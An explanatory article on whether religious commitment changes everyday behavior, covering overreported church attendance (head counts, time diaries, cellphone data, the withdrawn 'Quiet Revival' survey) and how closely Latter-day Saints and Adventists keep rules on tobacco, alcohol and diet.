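# Does Religious Commitment Change Everyday Behavior?

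## What would show that religious commitment changes behavior?

Religious commitment is a person's professed adherence to a religion as a guide to life. People show it through their beliefs, the religion they identify with, prayer and worship, and sometimes a formal promise such as a monk's vow. Psychologists, sociologists and economists study whether it changes everyday behavior, such as what people eat and drink, whom they sleep with, how much they give away, and whether they cheat.

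Many people have assumed that religious commitment changes behavior. Writing on toleration in 1689, John Locke argued against tolerating atheists because he thought promises and oaths could not bind them. Xygalatas and Lang (2017) quote the passage in *Prosociality and Religion*, a review of the evidence, and also cite the sociologist Mark Chaves, who calls it a fallacy to expect belief and conduct to match.

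Religion is a good test of how much a professed way of life affects behavior, mainly because many other commitments are too vague to check. Someone who says she values kindness has committed herself to very little that an observer could show she has neglected. But an observer could check whether a Muslim who believes God forbids wine drinks it, or whether a Catholic priest who promised to remain unmarried has married. Believers also tend to profess their commitment in public, often every week, so researchers can tell who has made it.

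Religious commitment is also broad. In *Gods and Goals*, Emmons (2008) describes religion as a source of goals that can affect every part of a person's life. Mahoney, Pargament and colleagues (2005) studied the ten main strivings of 150 adults in *A Higher Purpose*. Most of the adults saw those strivings as connected to God, and they gave family relationships some of the highest ratings. Emmons cautions, though, that a striving is what a person is trying to do, which may differ from what the person actually does.

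Some parts of religion are harder to test. "Love your neighbor" is as vague as any secular ideal, and some traditions center on rites more than on instructions for living. The clearest evidence comes from rules about food, drink, sex and attendance, where it is fairly obvious what counts as a breach.

### Belief, affiliation, practice and promise

Belief is what a person holds to be true, for instance that God exists. Affiliation is the religion a person claims. Practice covers acts such as praying, fasting and going to services. Sociologists usually distinguish these three, as Saroglou (2011) notes in *Believing, Bonding, Behaving, and Belonging*. A formal promise is a separate category because it has a date and names the conduct it concerns. One example is the abstinence pledge, an often public or written promise to have no sex before marriage.

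A person can easily identify with a religion without attending services, or believe in God without praying every day. PRRI (2026), an American research organization, surveyed 40,000 adults during 2025. Of these, 66% identified as Christian, 26% said they attended church weekly and 53% said they seldom or never went to services. Only 34% of the sample was not Christian, so at least 19% were Christians who seldom or never went, which is more than a quarter of all the Christians surveyed. Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* (2025) reports that 83% of American adults believe in God or a universal spirit, while 44% say they pray every day.

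The parts of religious commitment also decline at different times. *How religion declines around the world* (Hackett, 2025) uses surveys in 111 countries and territories to describe a common order of decline from one generation to the next. Attendance drops first, then the importance people give religion, then affiliation. In Senegal, adults under 40 are 14 percentage points less likely than older adults to attend weekly, yet almost everyone in both age groups identifies as Muslim and calls religion very important. In Denmark, 79% of older adults still belong to a religion, though few people of any age attend often or consider religion important.

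Researchers often combine religious belief, practice and felt importance into a single score for religiosity. Pew Research Center's *Religiousness varies a lot by race among Democrats, relatively little among Republicans* uses a typical one. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for prayer, belief in God, the importance of religion and attendance, for a total between 0 and 8. A woman who is certain of God and calls religion very important, but seldom prays and never attends, gets a 4. So does a man who gives the middle answer to all four questions. If he gave more to charity than she did, the score could not account for the difference.

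Saroglou defends the single score for some purposes. In a general population, which includes many people with no religion, the different measures rise and fall together closely enough for one number to capture a broad leaning toward or away from religion. Among religious people, the differences between measures matter more, and two measures can be related to the same outcome in opposite ways. For example, Saroglou, Clobert and colleagues (2020) found that belonging to a religious group was associated with higher life satisfaction, while believing was associated with lower life satisfaction. Using a score that already includes attendance to test whether religious people attend services more often would also be circular.

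### Three questions and an invented religion

"Does religion change behavior?" can mean at least three things: whether believers do what they profess, whether they behave differently from other people, and whether their religion causes the difference. Answering one of these questions settles very little about the others.

Suppose a religion forbids alcohol and an investigator can observe all drinking. In a given month, 40 of every 100 members drink, compared with 70 of every 100 of their neighbors, who belong to no religion. A critic could fairly cite the 40 percent figure as evidence that members often break their own rule, while a defender could cite it as evidence that they are much less likely to drink than their neighbors.

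Neither fact shows whether the religion changed its members' drinking. If 40 in 100 of the members were already drinking before they joined, and the neighbors' habits have not changed either, then the religion has attracted people who drank less to begin with and has probably changed few of them. If 70 in 100 drank before joining, the religion looks like a cause, although a serious illness might have prompted some of them both to join and to give up drinking.

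Members can keep a religion's rule without differing from their neighbors, as when 99 in 100 people in both groups never steal. A religion can also change its members' behavior even if they now behave like their neighbors. If it recruits heavily among people with a drinking problem, 95 in 100 members might have drunk before they joined and 70 in 100 might drink now. Even if 70 in 100 of their neighbors also drink, the religion may have changed a quarter of its members.

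How often believers fail to do what their religion requires depends on how much it requires. Someone who must pray five times a day has about 1,800 chances a year to miss a prayer, while someone whose religion sets no fixed prayers has none. Frequent failure may therefore reflect a demanding rule as much as weak commitment, so ranking religions by it would be a mistake.

### What people say they did

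No researcher can observe everything people do. Most research on religion and conduct relies on self-report, meaning what people say they did rather than what an observer or a record shows. Surveys are cheap, can reach tens of thousands of people, and can cover private behavior that no one could watch.

The best-known weakness of self-reports is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good to others or to oneself. Many societies admire both devotion and generosity, and Xygalatas and Lang report that people overstate both, with worship attendance a familiar example. The direction of the error depends on who is listening. In an Egyptian study they describe, Muslims exaggerated their religiosity to an interviewer in a headscarf, while Christians understated theirs. The form of the survey can also matter. When Pew Research Center moved its large study of American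 religion from the telephone to online and paper forms, it ran a separate telephone survey to find out which answers had changed only because there was no interviewer.

People sometimes misreport their own experience without lying. Xygalatas and colleagues fitted heart monitors to people taking part in a Spanish fire-walking ritual, and participants who remembered feeling calm had heart rates close to 200 beats a minute during the ritual.

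Comparisons based on self-reports are unreliable if one group exaggerates more than another. *Religion, Spirituality, and Altruism* (Saroglou, 2013) reports a modest, consistent link between religiosity and the habit of giving socially desirable answers. Some of the apparent difference between believers and others may therefore come from how they answer questionnaires. The problem is worst for prosocial behavior (conduct that benefits others, such as giving, helping, cooperating and dealing honestly) because nearly everyone wants credit for it. Researchers can avoid self-flattery by asking people's friends and siblings instead, but those friends and siblings may share the stereotype that religious people are kind.

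### Separating religion from the people it attracts

In the invented religion, the members who drank little before they joined are an example of selection, which occurs when an existing difference between people leads some of them to perform a religious act, such as joining. Selection is the main obstacle to any claim that religion causes good or bad conduct. People with cautious temperaments or strict parents may be more likely to join a demanding religion, and they would probably have behaved differently from their neighbors even if they had not joined.

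Researchers can reduce the problem by matching, which means comparing people who did something with similar people who did not. For each new member of the invented religion, a researcher would find an outsider of the same age, sex and income who drank about as much a year earlier, and whose parents drank about as much as the member's parents. If the members then drink less than their matches, selection on those traits cannot explain the difference, but selection on traits the researcher didn't measure still can. For example, a man who joins because he has resolved to change his life may have no match in the data, since few surveys measure resolve.

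A natural experiment avoids this problem by using an event outside people's control that changes their exposure to religion almost at random. Suppose a flood destroys the only church in some villages and spares the church in others nearby. The villagers did not choose where the flood hit, so a later difference in their conduct is unlikely to come from temperament. It could still come from other effects of the flood, so researchers put much of their work into showing that the event changed people's religious lives and little else.

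Experimenters cannot randomly assign people to a religion, but they can expose people to religious words, sounds, places or questions and then measure what they do. Psychologists call this method religious priming. It gives experimenters firm control over the cause they are testing, but that cause is a brief reminder of religion, which is much less than a religious life.

### Results that reach print

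Even well-designed studies can mislead readers because of publication bias, the distortion that arises when positive results are published more often than null results. Suppose twenty teams test whether hymns make people more generous, when in fact hymns have no effect. By the usual statistical standard, about one team will find an effect by chance. If only that team publishes, readers will see one false result and none of the nineteen correct ones. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, think publication bias has very likely inflated the average effects that social and personality psychologists report.

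A single team can produce the same distortion. A researcher who tests four measures of religiosity against five kinds of good conduct has twenty pairings to try, and a fair chance that at least one will look impressive. Preregistration guards against this by having the researcher publish the hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data, so that readers can tell a prediction from a chance finding. Funder and Ozer point out that such safeguards matter most when effects are small, because a little bias can then account for the whole result.

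### How much is a correlation of .10?

Researchers usually express the link between religiosity and conduct as a correlation (r), a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two measures move together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. A correlation can help show whether more religious people behave differently from less religious ones, but not why they differ or how many of them follow their own rules.

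A small correlation (r) is easier to understand as a count of people. Splitting 200 people at the median for religiosity gives a more religious 100 and a less religious 100. The same 200 can also be split at the median for charitable giving. If religiosity and giving are unrelated, 50 people in each religiosity group will be above the median for giving. If the two splits correlate at r, the number will be 50 + 50r among the more religious and 50 - 50r among the less religious, so an r of .10 means 55 against 45.

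If *a* is the number of people in the upper half on both measures, the correlation is r = *a*/50 - 1, because every row and column of the table adds up to 100. Rearranging gives *a* = 50 + 50r. Randolph and Edmondson (2005), in *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)*, describe the method and the criticisms of it. Some critics call it misleading because it assumes an even split that the real data may not have. For conduct that is very rare or nearly universal, the actual percentages are a better guide.

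The figure of 55 is exact only if researchers calculated r from the two halves. Most calculate it from finer scores, and cutting those scores in half loses information. For that case, Funder and Ozer give 50 + 100r/3 as a close approximation, or about 53 against 47. In *CL*, a teaching note on effect sizes, Wuensch (2015) also gets 53 for scores that follow a bell curve. A split of 55 against 45 is therefore a fair rough picture of r = .10, though if anything it slightly overstates the effect.

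Funder and Ozer offer some comparisons for judging the size of a correlation: about .11 for antihistamines and relief from a runny nose, .26 for the tendency of men to weigh more than women, and .44 for height and weight among American adults. By the usual statistical standard, a study of 400 people that finds a correlation of .10 cannot quite rule out a true correlation of zero. If the link were that weak, nobody could guess a stranger's religion from one act of giving.

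Small effects can add up when behavior is repeated. Funder and Ozer use an example from baseball, where a player's skill correlates at only about .06 with the result of a single turn at bat, but helps decide which teams reach the playoffs over a season of some 550 turns. A religion that changed its followers' everyday choices this slightly could still matter over a lifetime, provided the effect was real and did not fade with repetition.

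## Do people attend worship as often as they say?

Attendance at worship is easy to check in principle, but researchers know about it mostly from asking people. The American polling company Gallup began asking about churchgoing in 1939, and for almost sixty years about four in ten Americans said they went every week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Researchers Challenge Data on Churchgoing*. Gallup's usual question was "Did you, yourself, happen to attend church or synagogue in the last seven days?"

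### Counting heads

Hadaway and Marler (1998), in *Did You Really Go To Church This Week?*, explain why they came to doubt polls showing that 40% of Americans attended church. The population was growing, so if attendance had held steady at 40%, church membership should have grown too. But when they added up the membership of American denominations, the total had barely changed since the late 1960s. Perhaps people were still telling pollsters that they went to church while fewer of them actually went.

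In 1993 Kirk Hadaway, Penny Long Marler and Mark Chaves compared poll answers with attendance counts from Protestant churches in Ashtabula County, Ohio, and Catholic churches in 18 dioceses around the country. About 40% of Protestants told pollsters they had attended in the past week, but the counts implied that 20% had. For Catholics the figures were 50% and 28%.

The researchers later went back to Ashtabula County to count Catholics at Mass. The county's 13 parishes did not regularly record attendance, so the team went to every scheduled Mass, 38 in total, over several months. They found 24% of the county's Catholics at Mass in an average week. In a poll of county residents, 51% of Catholics said they had been to church in the past week.

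Many pastors were unsurprised by the study, but survey organizations and some sociologists objected strongly to it. Gallup suggested that people who doubted its figure were judging from places like big cities, where attendance tends to be low. That might explain why readers believed the study, but it doesn't explain the gap in a rural Ohio county.

Other critics pointed to faults in the counts. Smith (1996), in *A Review of Church Attendance Measures*, lists several, including missed services outside the weekend and the difficulty of separating adults from children in a total. Converting a head count to a percentage also requires the number of Catholics or Protestants living in the area, and an error in that number makes the percentage wrong. Smith thinks the counts probably exaggerated the problem.

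Michael Hout and Andrew Greeley, sociologists who defended the polls, tried to find people with less reason to exaggerate. They looked at well-educated skeptics and at what married people said about their spouses' attendance, on the theory that it is easier to be honest about someone else. They concluded that about 91 of every 100 people who said they had attended really had. Smith ran a similar check on surveys from the late 1980s, in which 44.7% of married people said they had gone to church in the past week and 42.8% said their spouse had.

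The comparison of spouses is clever, but it is weak evidence that people report their attendance accurately. A woman who thinks of herself as a churchgoer may well think of herself and her husband as a churchgoing couple, and so overstate his attendance for the same reason she overstates her own. The two figures could therefore agree even if both were too high.

### What time diaries changed

A time diary records everything a person did over a set period, usually one day. In a study published in 1998, Stanley Presser and Linda Stinson used time-diary interviews that the University of Maryland conducted between 1992 and 1994. On a Monday, interviewers asked people what they had been doing from midnight on Saturday, then what they did next, and so on through Sunday. The interviewers did not mention church, so respondents who had gone had to bring it up themselves.

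In these diary interviews, 27% of people reported attending services on Sunday. Smith's adjustment for people who worship only on other days raises this to 29.6%. Standard surveys from the same period put weekly attendance between 37% and 43%. Using the middle survey estimate, about 74 of every 100 people who told pollsters they had attended would have said so in a diary. The head counts implied only 52 to 59.

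Diaries narrowed the gap but did not close it. Respondents can still invent a trip to church or report last week's trip as this week's, an error survey researchers call telescoping. The diary figures may therefore be a little high, and the head counts may be a little low. Smith notes that nobody had checked the lower figures against individual respondents' attendance.

If the form of the question matters this much, a better question might produce more accurate answers. Smith reviews three attempts to write one. In one, Gallup asked some respondents to name the church they had attended, and reported attendance fell only from 41% to 40%. In another, interviewers for the National Election Studies, an academic survey of American voters, told people that regular churchgoers sometimes miss a week and asked them to recall the weather on the way and the hymns. Of those people, 31.9% reported attending,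 compared with 32.3% of those asked the ordinary question.

The third attempt, on the 1996 General Social Survey, had more success. Interviewers asked whether people had seen a doctor, eaten at a restaurant, gone to the movies or attended religious services in the last seven days. Reported attendance was 30.6%, compared with 37.1% for Gallup's question. But Smith notes that the people who happened to get the new question also attended less often by another measure, which may explain much of the drop.

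The same survey included follow-up questions about what people had counted as a religious service. Some had gone to a Bible study group or choir practice, and a few had watched a service on television. When Smith removed these, the best estimate of attendance at worship fell to 28%, close to the diary figure.

One man in Ashtabula County counted mowing the church lawn on a Saturday as attending worship. But Hadaway and Marler found such loose definitions among fewer than 2% of the people they polled, so these explain little of the county's gap between reported and actual attendance.

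### Reporting an identity

Even if most of these people attended no service of any kind, Hadaway and Marler do not think they were lying in the usual sense of the word. They quote a longtime staff member of the National Council of Churches, who admitted that she would tell Gallup she had attended even in a week when she had not. She was an active member who rarely missed a service, and she thought "no" would be more misleading than a false "yes" because it would put her among the people who don't go to church.

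The sociologist Philip Brenner has developed this explanation in later research. He argues that when pollsters ask whether people attended worship last week, many take it as a question about whether they are churchgoers. They answer that question sincerely, so the pollster records some of them as having attended when they did not.

If this account is right, the people who exaggerate will mostly be those who consider themselves regular attenders. If people only wanted to impress the interviewer, someone who goes twice a year would have at least as much reason to exaggerate. In *Testing the attendance gap in a conservative church*, Marler and Hadaway (1999) polled members of a large evangelical church during the week after a Sunday service and compared each member's answer with whether they had actually been there. Most of those who wrongly said they had attended described themselves as going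 every week. Members who normally went once a month or less usually reported their absence correctly.

The poll covered only members of one congregation in the American South, so it can't show how people with no church would answer. Its results fit Brenner's account well. They also change what the gap implies about religious commitment, because the people with the largest gap between reported and actual attendance are fairly committed and attend often, though less often than they believe a person like them should.

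People can also keep a religious identity after they stop the behavior that created it. The Archdiocese of San Francisco has counted attendance at Mass since 1961, and over the next 35 years it fell from 205,000 to 107,000. Surveys of the area in 1972 and 1996 found no similar fall in the number of Catholics or in the share of them who said they attended. Hackett describes a similar order of decline, in which attendance drops first and affiliation last, but in San Francisco reported attendance also lagged behind actual attendance.

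That is also a reason for caution about recent trends. *Religious observance in US ‘stable,’ combined research says* (Brumley, 2026) describes an analysis of 2026 polls by Pew Research Center and the Knight Foundation, in which attendance had risen from its lows during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some rise was to be expected as churches reopened, but polls alone cannot show how much of the reported rise reflects actual attendance.

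### Other countries

People overreport attendance in other countries too. Hadaway and Marler repeated their Ohio study in a county in Ontario, Canada, and found a proportionally similar gap. In Britain, 21% of people said they had attended in the past week when pollsters asked the question used in American polls, while church censuses and other counts put actual attendance at around 10%.

British pollsters normally asked people what they had done the previous weekend and offered a list that included watching television, taking a walk and going to church. Asked this way, 14% said they had gone to church. In Australia, asking people how long it was since they last went to church gave an attendance figure of 15%, compared with slightly over 20% for the American wording.

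Differences in question wording had distorted comparisons between countries. Writers usually compared the American poll figure of 40% with the lower British figures, which made Americans look three or four times as likely to go to church. With the same question in both countries, they were about twice as likely, so part of their reputation for unusual devotion came from the wording of a poll.

### Two million phones

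Head counts and one-day diaries give an estimate of how many people worship in a given week, but they don't show whether the same people come back the next week. If 20% of a town is in church every Sunday, the same fifth of the town could be going each time, or everyone could be going one week in five.

In *Religious Worship Attendance in America* (2024), the economist Devin Pope used cellphone locations to follow the same people from April 2019 to February 2020. He obtained records from a company that collects locations through phone apps, and kept about 2.1 million phones that had registered at least one visit on 325 of the 335 days in that period. He could locate a typical phone in this group for 18 to 20 hours a day.

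Pope counted a visit as worship if the phone was at a religious site on that religion's main day of worship, which was Sunday for most Christians, Friday for Muslims, and Friday evening through Saturday for Jews. Each phone could have at most one counted visit a week, for a maximum of 47. Pope classified phone owners with at least 36 visits as weekly attenders, which allows for missing about one service a month, and those with at least 11 as monthly attenders.

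By this measure, 5% of Americans attended weekly, while 22% said they did in a Pew survey. The monthly figures were closer, at 21% in the phone data and 30% in the survey. For attendance at least once in the year, the phone figure was higher, at 73% against 46% in the survey. Pew had told people to leave out weddings and funerals, but Pope could not exclude them from the phone data.

Pope then tried counting visits on any day of the week, which raised the weekly figure to 9%. Pope treats this as an upper bound, since it includes parents who drop a child at a church preschool every Tuesday. But it limits only how much the choice of days could have lowered the original figure, because both figures miss people who attended without their phones.

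Weekly attendance differed a great deal by religion. About 13% of Americans went to Catholic churches more often than to any other kind of religious site, but only 0.26% of Americans were weekly Catholic attenders, or about 1 in 50 of that group. The share who attended weekly was about 1 in 7 among Latter-day Saints (Mormons) and about 1 in 14 among Protestants. Surveys suggest that the country has about five times as many weekly Catholic attenders as weekly Latter-day Saint attenders, but Pope's records show slightly more Latter-day Saints.

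Some of this difference may come from the method. Catholics can meet their Sunday obligation at a Saturday evening Mass, and Pope's main measure excludes Saturdays. But counting every day of the week raised the number of people at Catholic churches by about half, roughly the same increase as at Protestant churches, so Saturday Mass probably does not explain most of the difference. The figure for Jews, only 0.01% of Americans counted as weekly attenders, is much less reliable because Orthodox Jews do not use phones on the Sabbath and phone data would miss their attendance.

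### How good is the 5% figure?

The demographer Lyman Stone praised much of the paper but rejected its estimate of how many Americans attend. He argued that people leave their phones at home when they go to church, and that the signal inside may be poor. Nobody knows how large these effects are. Stone advised Pope to present the work as a study of patterns among religious people and to drop the claim about the whole population.

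Pope had tested the phone records against places with known attendance, and their accuracy varied. For a sample of baseball games, the estimated average crowd was 30,364, close to the true average of 30,313. For basketball, the estimate was 12,532, about 30% below the true figure of 17,874. The records also missed about 30% of visits to AMC movie theaters. At Target stores, they showed far more visits than sales, though some shoppers buy nothing and families often pay together.

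Pope, an economist, replied to Stone in *Response from Devin Pope, on religious attendance*, on the blog Marginal Revolution. He agreed that the limitations were real but thought they were smaller than Stone did. About half of the movie theater shortfall arose because the database was missing some theaters. Pope had also surveyed about 5,000 people online. Of those who attended services, 87% said they always or almost always took their phones, compared with 95% for movie theaters. Pope argued that surveys also have serious faults, and that there is no third method for counting people who attend most weeks.

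Pope is right about the lack of alternatives. But the 87% is less reassuring than it looks, partly because it is self-reported and partly because Pope counts people as weekly attenders only if the records show at least 36 visits in 47 weeks. A woman who attends in 45 of those weeks and carries her phone three times in four would be recorded at church about 34 times (45 × 0.75). If she forgets the phone at random, she has a little over one chance in four of reaching 36. Among people like her, the records would miss only a quarter of the visits but nearly three-quarters of the weekly attenders.

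Poor signal could have the same effect. If the records missed 30% of every churchgoer's visits, as they did for basketball crowds, someone who never skipped a Sunday would average only 33 recorded visits and would usually fail to qualify. If they missed 15%, the movie theater shortfall after accounting for the missing theaters, that person would average 40 and qualify easily, but someone who went 42 times would average just under 36.

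Pope repeated the analysis using only phones with a known location for at least 20 hours a day. This cut the sample by three-quarters, but the weekly share stayed at 5%. The result counts against the idea that the share was low because phones were failing to send their location. It does not address Stone's concern about people leaving their phones at home, because those phones can still send their location all day.

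Another, less discussed uncertainty comes from the database, which listed about 228,000 places of worship in a country with around 380,000. Pope used a fuller list from 2023 to help scale up the results. Small percentages were multiplied by about 1.66, so the weekly share was a little under 3% before adjustment. Pope chose a scale with smaller multipliers for larger percentages, because simple multiplication could have pushed some of them past 100%. Working backward, the 73% who attended at least once would have been roughly 48% before adjustment, so the 73% figure depends heavily on the scale.

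The sample may also include too few churchgoers. It has somewhat too many people from wealthier neighborhoods, and weekly attenders tended to live in slightly poorer ones. It may include too few older people as well, since fewer of them own smartphones.

The gap is smaller in a comparison that avoids the threshold. Pope estimates from phone data that about 45 million people, or 14% of Americans, worshipped in a typical week. The American Time Use Survey, a government survey in which people describe the previous day, put attendance on a typical Sunday in 2019 at 19%. If 22% of Americans really went every week, and some occasional attenders joined them, Sunday attendance should have been above 20%. Both sources therefore suggest that people overstate their attendance, modestly according to the survey and by more according to the phone data.

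The exact figure of 5% deserves little weight. The broader finding that fewer Americans attend every week than say they do is much better supported, because head counts, diaries and phone data have different flaws but all support it. The National Bureau of Economic Research also issued Pope's paper, but its version is marked "currently unavailable," without a stated reason. The University of Chicago's version remains online.

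### Where else the phones went

Pope also used these records to measure visits to places that many religions disapprove of. The table shows the share of phones recorded at each kind of place at least once. The "at least once" column includes monthly and weekly attenders, and the monthly column includes weekly attenders.

| Place visited | Never at worship | At worship at least once | Monthly or more | Weekly |
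|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip club | 2% | 2% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Casino | 37% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Liquor store | 46% | 47% | 42% | 39% |
| Tobacco store | 60% | 63% | 62% | 61% |

Going to worship once or twice a year made no visible difference. Weekly attenders were less than half as likely to go to a strip club as people who never attended, but so few people went at all that the gap was about one person in a hundred. The difference for liquor stores was small, and 39% of weekly attenders went to one. They weren't necessarily breaking a rule, since many churches permit moderate drinking. Among Latter-day Saints, whose church forbids alcohol, 32% visited a liquor store, the lowest share of any religion Pope compared.

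Pope warns against reading any of this as the effect of religion, because the records do not include age or sex. A congregation with many older women would have few members who visit strip clubs, regardless of its religious teaching. The same caution applies to the finding that phones linked to mosques had the highest rate of strip club visits, at about 5%.

Some of the recorded visits probably never took place. Nearly every phone in the sample registered at least one trip to a gym during the year, and it is hard to believe that nearly all Americans went to one. Jehovah's Witnesses had one of the highest rates of visits to tobacco stores, although their religion forbids smoking. A phone can register at a shop because its owner was next door or was buying something else. Errors like these tend to make groups look more alike, so the real difference between weekly attenders and others could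 be larger than the table shows.

### The Quiet Revival

A survey can also go wrong because its respondents are not who they appear to be. In April 2025 Bible Society, a British Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, which claimed that churchgoing in England and Wales had risen sharply. Its main figures came from two surveys by the polling company YouGov. According to Christianity Daily's *YouGov plans new survey following Quiet Revival debate*, the share of adults who identified as Christian and attended church at least monthly appeared to rise from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024, and from 4% to 16% among people aged 18 to 24.

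Bible Society withdrew its Quiet Revival report on March 26, 2026. YouGov had told the charity that some of YouGov's anti-fraud measures were not properly applied in 2024, and that it could now identify some respondents as fraudulent, according to the Baptist Times' *Quiet Revival report withdrawn*. Those measures should have removed duplicate responses, participants outside the United Kingdom and people who clicked through without reading the questions, according to Christian Today's *Christians take stock after withdrawal of Bible Society's ‘Quiet Revival’ report*.

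YouGov drew its respondents from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who sign up to take surveys, often for small payments. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* explains why such panels can mislead, especially about the young. Some members give whatever answers will finish the survey fastest, and young respondents are especially likely to answer "yes" whatever the question. In one test, 12% of young respondents claimed to have a license to pilot a nuclear submarine. If respondents like these also say "yes" to churchgoing, a survey can overstate how many young people attend church.

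This error differs from the one Hadaway and Marler found, in which real churchgoers counted a service they had missed. Some of YouGov's respondents may never have been to Britain. Overreporting can leave a trend intact if people exaggerate by the same amount each year, but a batch of fraudulent answers in one survey can create a false trend.

The British Social Attitudes survey avoids the problem by choosing addresses at random. The share of adults in Britain who were Christian and attended at least monthly fell from 12% in 2018 to 9% in 2024, and from 8% to 6% among those aged 18 to 34. NatCen's *No revival in sight* adds the results for 2025, when 5% of adults said they attended a Christian service every week, compared with 8% in 2018. Weekly attendance among the under-35s was 4%, about the same as before the pandemic. It fell most among people aged 70 and over, from 18% in 2017 to 9%.

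These are still self-reports, and random sampling doesn't prevent real churchgoers from overstating how often they attend. The survey also moved from face-to-face interviews to mainly online answers in 2020. People may exaggerate less when no interviewer is present, so part of the drop since 2018 could reflect more honest answers. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because attendance figures from the large denominations also remain below pre-pandemic levels, as the social scientist David Voas has pointed out.

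Bible Society maintains that its main message was substantially true. Its follow-up report cited a 2024 Pew survey in which 50% of Christians aged 18 to 34 attended at least monthly, against 34% of older Christians. NatCen found a smaller gap, averaging six points, that existed before the pandemic. Young people are also much less likely to identify as Christian. In 2025, 25% of people under 35 identified as Christian and 26% of those attended monthly, or between 6 and 7 in every 100 young adults. For people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52% and 20%, or about 10 in every 100.

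Paul Williams, the charity's chief executive, told the blog Psephizo that YouGov would repeat the survey with its safeguards working and a new report would probably appear in October 2026. He also said in Psephizo's *What has happened to the Quiet Revival?* that the charity was looking for other firms to run random-sample surveys. The repeat survey's results do not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

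## Do believers follow their religion's rules on food, drink, prayer and sex?

Death records can help show whether members of a religion that forbids tobacco really avoid it, because decades of smoking raise the risk of lung cancer even if the smoker hides the habit. No such check exists for most religious rules, and the evidence gets weaker as the conduct gets more private. Even for a public activity like churchgoing, people who overstate how often they attend leave no trace.

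### Tobacco and alcohol among Latter-day Saints

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints forbids tobacco, alcohol, coffee, tea and illegal drugs. Members call this rule the Word of Wisdom, after a revelation that the Church's founder, Joseph Smith, reported in 1833. Members need a permit called a temple recommend to enter the Church's temples. To get one, they must tell a church leader that they keep the Word of Wisdom.

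The best evidence on tobacco comes from *Health Practices and Cancer Mortality among Active California Mormons* (Enstrom, 1998). In late 1979, Enstrom sent questionnaires to the households of California's high priests, who hold the highest rank in the Church's lay priesthood. The 5,231 high priests and 4,613 wives who replied reported using almost no tobacco, alcohol or caffeine. Enstrom then tracked their deaths through 1987. The high priests had 7 lung cancer deaths for every 100 expected among white American men of the same ages.

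Only about four in ten questionnaires came back, and high priests who smoked may have been less likely to reply. But Enstrom also had church and state death records for all of California's high priests, about 21,000 men on average, including those who never replied. As a group, they had 20 lung cancer deaths for every 100 expected. Such a low rate would be unlikely if many of them smoked secretly, especially since some had probably smoked before joining the Church.

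The records are much weaker evidence about alcohol, because a low overall death rate can't distinguish an abstainer from a churchgoer who has a glass of wine with dinner. The high priests who replied had 47 deaths from all causes for every 100 expected, but white male nonsmokers of any religion who went to church weekly in Alameda County, California, did about as well, at 42 per 100. *Lifestyle and reduced mortality among active California Mormons, 1980-2004* (2008) extended the study to 24 years and again found similar death rates among similar people of all religions.

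High priests are also unusual members, because the Church would have been unlikely to promote a man who smoked. Merrill (2004), in *Life Expectancy among LDS and Non-LDS in Utah*, linked death certificates from all of Utah for 1994 to 1998 with church membership records. Latter-day Saints made up about 70% of the state's population but 51% of the white men who died of lung cancer. In surveys, 6.5% of Utah's Latter-day Saints smoked, compared with 23.7% of other residents. Ordinary members therefore seem to have been more likely than high priests to break the rule against smoking, but much less likely to smoke than their neighbors.

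Merrill estimates that tobacco explains only about 1.5 years of the 7.3-year gap in life expectancy between Latter-day Saint men and other men in Utah. So the gap is a poor measure of how well members keep the rule.

For the other banned substances, researchers have to rely on what members say. *The Word of Wisdom in Contemporary American Mormonism* (Ferguson, Knoll and Riess, 2018) reports a 2016 survey that asked 1,156 American Latter-day Saints what they had consumed in the past six months. Only 45% said they had avoided everything on the banned list. The figure was 62% among people who held a temple recommend, although members are supposed to tell a church leader that they keep the rule in order to get one.

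| Used in the past six months | All members | Temple recommend holders | Living in Utah | Living elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 35% | 18% | 22% | 40% |
| Alcohol | 25% | 11% | 12% | 30% |
| Tea (not herbal) | 25% | 18% | 20% | 27% |
| Tobacco | 17% | 10% | 9% | 19% |

Some of the recommend holders may have lied in their interviews. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that others may think they keep the Word of Wisdom if they keep it most of the time, and the interviewer doesn't spell out what keeping it means.

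There is also reason to doubt the survey, which used an online panel. Among members who called themselves "very active", 3.5% reported using drugs such as heroin or cocaine. Among weekly churchgoers, 12.5% reported using tobacco, while Merrill puts cigarette smoking among weekly attenders at under 1%. The survey's figure covers any tobacco use in six months, but that may not explain such a large difference. A few careless or fraudulent respondents can badly inflate a rare answer, as YouGov's trouble with its British churchgoing survey showed. The true share of members who keep every ban could well be higher than 45%.

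The figure for alcohol is better supported because other surveys roughly agree with it. Gallup found that 18% of Latter-day Saints drink at least occasionally. An earlier analysis of the General Social Survey, which Ferguson and colleagues cite, put the figure at 27%, compared with 71% of Americans overall.

### What Adventists give up

The Seventh-day Adventist Church, a Protestant church with more than 21 million members, treats some health rules as much more binding than others. New members vow to give up alcohol, tobacco and the meats the Bible calls unclean, such as pork. The church can expel a member for drinking or smoking. It strongly recommends a vegetarian diet but doesn't require one or discipline anyone for eating meat.

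*Health Beliefs, Behavior, Spiritual Growth, and Salvation in a Global Population* (McBride, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) reports on a survey of 63,756 Adventists around the world. In the survey, 97% said they abstained from tobacco and 91% from alcohol, but only about 19% were vegetarian or vegan. About 45% thought they could choose which parts of the church's health teaching to follow.

Local teams collected most of the answers at church services, and the questionnaire took an hour or more. The respondents were therefore committed members, including the 9% who didn't claim to abstain from alcohol. Members who had stopped attending would probably have reported following the rules less closely. An earlier American estimate was that only 60% of Adventists abstained from alcohol, but it was based on fewer than 30 people.

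Adventists' diets vary widely by region. More than half of North American Adventists are vegetarian or vegan, the highest share anywhere, according to Christianity Today (2021), but only 4% of them consider the diet necessary for salvation. Worldwide, more than 47% of members believed, contrary to church doctrine, that keeping the health teaching completely would assure their salvation. Most of those members lived in the Southern Hemisphere. Fear for their souls doesn't seem to be why North American Adventists avoid meat. They may find varied vegetarian food easier to buy, or care more about their health.

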